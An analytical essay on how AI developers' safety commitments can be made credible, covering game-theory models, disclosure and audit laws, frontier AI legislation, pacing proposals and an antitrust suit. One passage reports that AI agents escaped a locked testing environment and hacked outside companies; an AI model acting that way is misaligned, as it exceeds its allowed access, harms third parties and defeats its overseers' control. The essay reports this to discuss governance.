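Gan's pledge fails because nothing happens to a lab that breaks it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who can attach a punishment to their promises. Two developers race for a large prize. Each works either safely, which is slower and costs more, or unsafely, which risks a disaster that destroys the developer's winnings.

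If unsafe work is *s* times as fast as safe work, the developers' interests conflict with the common good only when the risk of disaster is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). At 1.5 times the speed, that range is 33% to 78%. Below 33%, taking the risk is better for everyone, and above 78%, developers choose safety without encouragement.

Before the race, two competing developers can agree to work safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. A developer that refuses may take risks without punishment. If a developer agrees and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. Careful developers work safely only with a partner that has also committed, so a developer can't exploit them by refusing to agree.

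Han and colleagues then let successful strategies spread by imitation. Developers who commit, comply and punish cheats become the most common type in the lower part of the conflict zone, and safe work also prevails in the upper part. Where risk-taking is better for everyone, developers decline to commit. Punishing all unsafe work would have discouraged risk-taking there too, which is why Han and colleagues prefer voluntary commitments to blanket penalties.

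Punishing developers who break their commitments works less well when it slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat. Some developers then commit and cheat anyway. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation instead, which would raise the penalty for adopting AI in the two-competitor model. That works only if the audience cares, and voters don't seem to have punished parties for deceptive AI.

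It is also unclear how an AI company would slow a rival's research. A government could do it by withholding a licence, so the version with an outside institution seems more realistic for AI.

### Limits that others can see

A competitor can also reassure others by giving up the ability to misbehave. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) imagine pairs of people who face a prisoner's dilemma and act through AI agents. A user can choose an unconstrained agent or a "moral" one that can only cooperate, and the other side sees the choice before acting.

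In Ao and Wu's model, some people are conditional cooperators, who would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. The rest are selfish, and nobody can tell the two types apart. In a numerical illustration, a person earns 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation. Without moral AI, they cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. With it, some cooperation occurs whenever they make up more than a sixth of the population, because anyone who meets a moral agent knows what it will do.

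Suppose conditional cooperators are 40% of the population. Without moral AI, everyone defects and earns 1. With it, 70% of the conditional cooperators choose a moral agent. Conditional cooperators' earnings then rise to about 1.3 on average, and selfish people's rise to about 2.1 because they exploit every moral agent they meet.

Ao and Wu assume that the type with higher earnings becomes more common over time. As conditional cooperators become rarer, moral agents have fewer people to reassure and become less attractive. When conditional cooperators fall to 20% of the population, only a fifth of them still choose a moral agent. When they fall to a sixth of the population, nobody does, so the technology has eliminated the demand for itself.

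In the two-competitor model, a visible limit on a company's AI use lowers *q*, the probability that its rival assigns to the company adopting AI. A publisher that knows its rival cannot use AI will abstain too if the chance of discovery is 40%, but at 20% it will adopt AI and collect the gain. A company should therefore find out whether its rival would abstain or adopt before committing to a limit.

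A limit on what an AI agent will do gives others no reassurance if they can't see it. If they notice it only half the time, the share of conditional cooperators below which people stop choosing moral agents rises from a sixth of the population to a third. An emerging standard for AI agents requires each one to present an "Agent Card" listing its provider and capabilities, but the card does not certify what the agent would refuse to do. Occasional failures of the limit matter less than invisibility. A limit that users can sometimes bypass still provides most of the reassurance and lets them occasionally defect, so people keep choosing it for longer.

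If people can refuse to deal with someone after seeing their agent, however, everyone might choose a moral agent, including the selfish, because people with unconstrained agents would find no partners. Both types would then earn 3, and the selfish would lose their advantage. But Ao and Wu show that the selfish could still do better, so the right to refuse does not guarantee this result. The model is also a theory about slow changes in a population, and nobody has tested it on actual users of AI.

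### Labels on advertisements and audits of hiring software

Lawmakers can raise the chance of discovery by requiring adopters to disclose their use of AI. If every adopter complied, the chance would be 100%, and abstaining would be the better choice in the two-competitor model whatever the rival did. By March 2026, 28 American states had laws on AI in political advertising, most of which require disclosure rather than ban its use, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Many of the laws apply to campaigns but not to social media users who spread AI-generated videos.

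In the Wesleyan Media Project's September count, 69% of AI advertisements had no disclaimer, and these accounted for 78% of the spending. The average unlabelled advertisement therefore had about 1.6 times as much spent on it as the average labelled one. Without a label, viewers often had to recognise the AI for themselves. Some of the unlabelled advertisements may have run where no law required a label, so these figures do not measure lawbreaking.

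Campaigns can also comply without telling viewers much. Ken Paxton's video of John Cornyn dancing ended with a disclosure in small type, and the political consultants' experiment found that many viewers miss such disclosures. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University researcher who studies deepfakes, told Reuters that disclaimers don't seem to stop false advertisements from persuading voters. And if only some campaigns obey a labelling law, only those campaigns suffer the AI penalty.

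New York City's hiring-audit law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, has a similar weakness. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring. Employers that use such software must have it independently audited for bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices.

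The remaining employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may use no such software, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to the software it uses. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell an employer that doesn't use the software from one that is breaking the law. Publishing an unfavourable audit could invite a discrimination suit, which gives an employer a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

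Enforcement relied on complaints, but applicants who don't know that software scored them can't complain about it. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City had received two complaints in two years. The city's own review of 32 companies had found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The law provides for fines of up to $1,500 per violation, but fines deter few employers if the authorities miss most violations. Drug testing in cycling worked better because testers looked for violations themselves.

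### Laws for frontier AI developers

States have also begun to regulate the companies that build the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks too and to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

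These laws make it harder to break a promise secretly. A whistleblower inside a lab can learn things that no customer could. But the developers write their own frameworks, so a company can still loosen its rules openly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did before their rivals had broken any. The laws make unilateral commitments more credible, but they don't set a common limit on how fast or how far companies may go.

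The fines are small too. RAISE caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company it covers and less than 0.01% of the revenue Anthropic expected for 2026. The publicity after a violation might cost a company like Anthropic far more than the fine.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further on detection. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can look for problems that a company has not noticed or does not want to report. New York City's experience suggests that the law's effect will depend largely on whether the state checks that the audits take place and are thorough.

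Congress may replace these laws before anyone can measure their effect. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted a federal bill on frontier AI safety, after Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A single federal rule would bind companies in every state, which helps when they are racing each other, but a weak one could cancel the Illinois audits before they start.

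### Proposals to slow down together

Support for a common limit on AI development grew in July 2026, after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He added that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

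A week later, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. According to SiliconANGLE, they said these tools did not yet exist.

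The statement acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Most staff did not sign. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reports that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google had signed as of the first evening, though prominent researchers were more likely to sign. These figures don't show how many of the rest disagreed and how many had not seen the statement.

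On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such legislation would address both weaknesses of the White House accord by binding every lab and limiting speed as well as requiring audits.

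On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed instead that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures on that measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it.

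The choice of measure matters because a limit that companies can game is little better than one they can break undetected. Waiting periods are easier to understand but would need inspectors who know when a lab has finished a model and what it is using the model for. Amodei's inside evaluators could supply that information, but neither proposal is binding yet.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow AI development when they endorsed Amodei's proposal, and that slower progress makes paid subscriptions less valuable (Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)). They also cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination.

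Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to competitors taking a "shortcut" by agreeing on restraint among themselves. If they are right, American law forbids a private agreement that might achieve more than unilateral restraint, which is legal but achieves little in Gan's model. A common limit would then have to come from the government.

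The suit may fail because executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily agreed to act on it, but the risk of litigation can still discourage companies from discussing details. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

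Gan thinks regulators could distinguish safety and pacing standards from agreements on prices or output. He cites Justice Department guidance under which officials weigh the effects of certain joint research and standard-setting instead of condemning it outright. In Gan's model, a common limit frees computing power for customers but delays better models, so subscribers might get more use out of a weaker product. The model has no prices, so it can't show whether they would be better or worse off overall.

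### Whether common rules protect the leading companies

Critics suspect that leading companies want common rules to protect themselves from competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the plan outside Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

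Small companies have a more practical complaint, which is that a compliance cost a large company hardly notices can be a serious burden for a start-up. LawAI makes this point about fines and regulation in general. Start-ups may also have less influence over the rules. When the White House discussed rules for frontier models in August, it invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. Smaller labs were unhappy that the rules remained private (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

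Supporters of regulation reply that the rules can exempt small companies. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should reduce the burden on companies that aren't building the most advanced models. New York does this by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue, so a start-up has no compliance costs until it is large enough to afford a compliance department.

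An exemption addresses the complaint about costs much better than it addresses Karpf's argument. If every lab slows equally, the leader stays ahead, and a challenger loses the chance to catch up by working faster or taking more risks, even if compliance is free. In Gan's model, equal compliance also preserves the order in which the labs arrive.

Competition also conflicts with restraint. With Gan's baseline prize and contest sensitivity, two racing labs would devote 11% of their computing power to research, three would devote 50% and four would devote 95%. Labs can hold back more easily when there are fewer of them, so a rule that kept new labs out might make the race safer while enriching the companies already in it. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by letting officials or independent assessors who have no stake in the leading labs decide on limits and exemptions. Profiting from a rule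 would not make the leading labs' support for it insincere, since the same rule can also protect the public.

### Professional bodies, staff and buyers

Professional bodies can raise the penalty for members who break a norm, but they have little power over anyone else. The American Association of Political Consultants condemned deceptive deepfakes as a breach of its ethics code in 2023. The Republicans' Senate campaign arm still made them in 2026. A consultant who fears expulsion may decline such work, but a campaign can hire a non-member or make the video itself.

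Staff have more influence when their employer can't easily replace them. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly 1,000 people at the two companies signed the letter supporting Anthropic's limits. They organised across competing companies to try to stop the Pentagon from replacing one supplier with the other, but OpenAI still took the military work.

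A union contract can bind employers more firmly. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the major Hollywood studios let writers use AI with the company's consent, barred studios from requiring it, and made studios disclose any AI-generated material they gave writers. Because the agreement covered the studios together, none lost ground to another by complying. American law also shields genuine collective bargaining from most antitrust claims, a protection competitors lack when they negotiate a common limit only among themselves.

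Buyers can organise too, by refusing suppliers that won't accept a limit. This resembles the right to refuse in Ao and Wu's model, where even selfish people use moral agents if they would otherwise find no partners. In the two-competitor model, the buyers' business would increase what an abstainer earns and reduce what an adopter gains. A boycott by a few buyers achieves little if others will still deal with the adopter, and the Pentagon used the same kind of buying power to push against limits.
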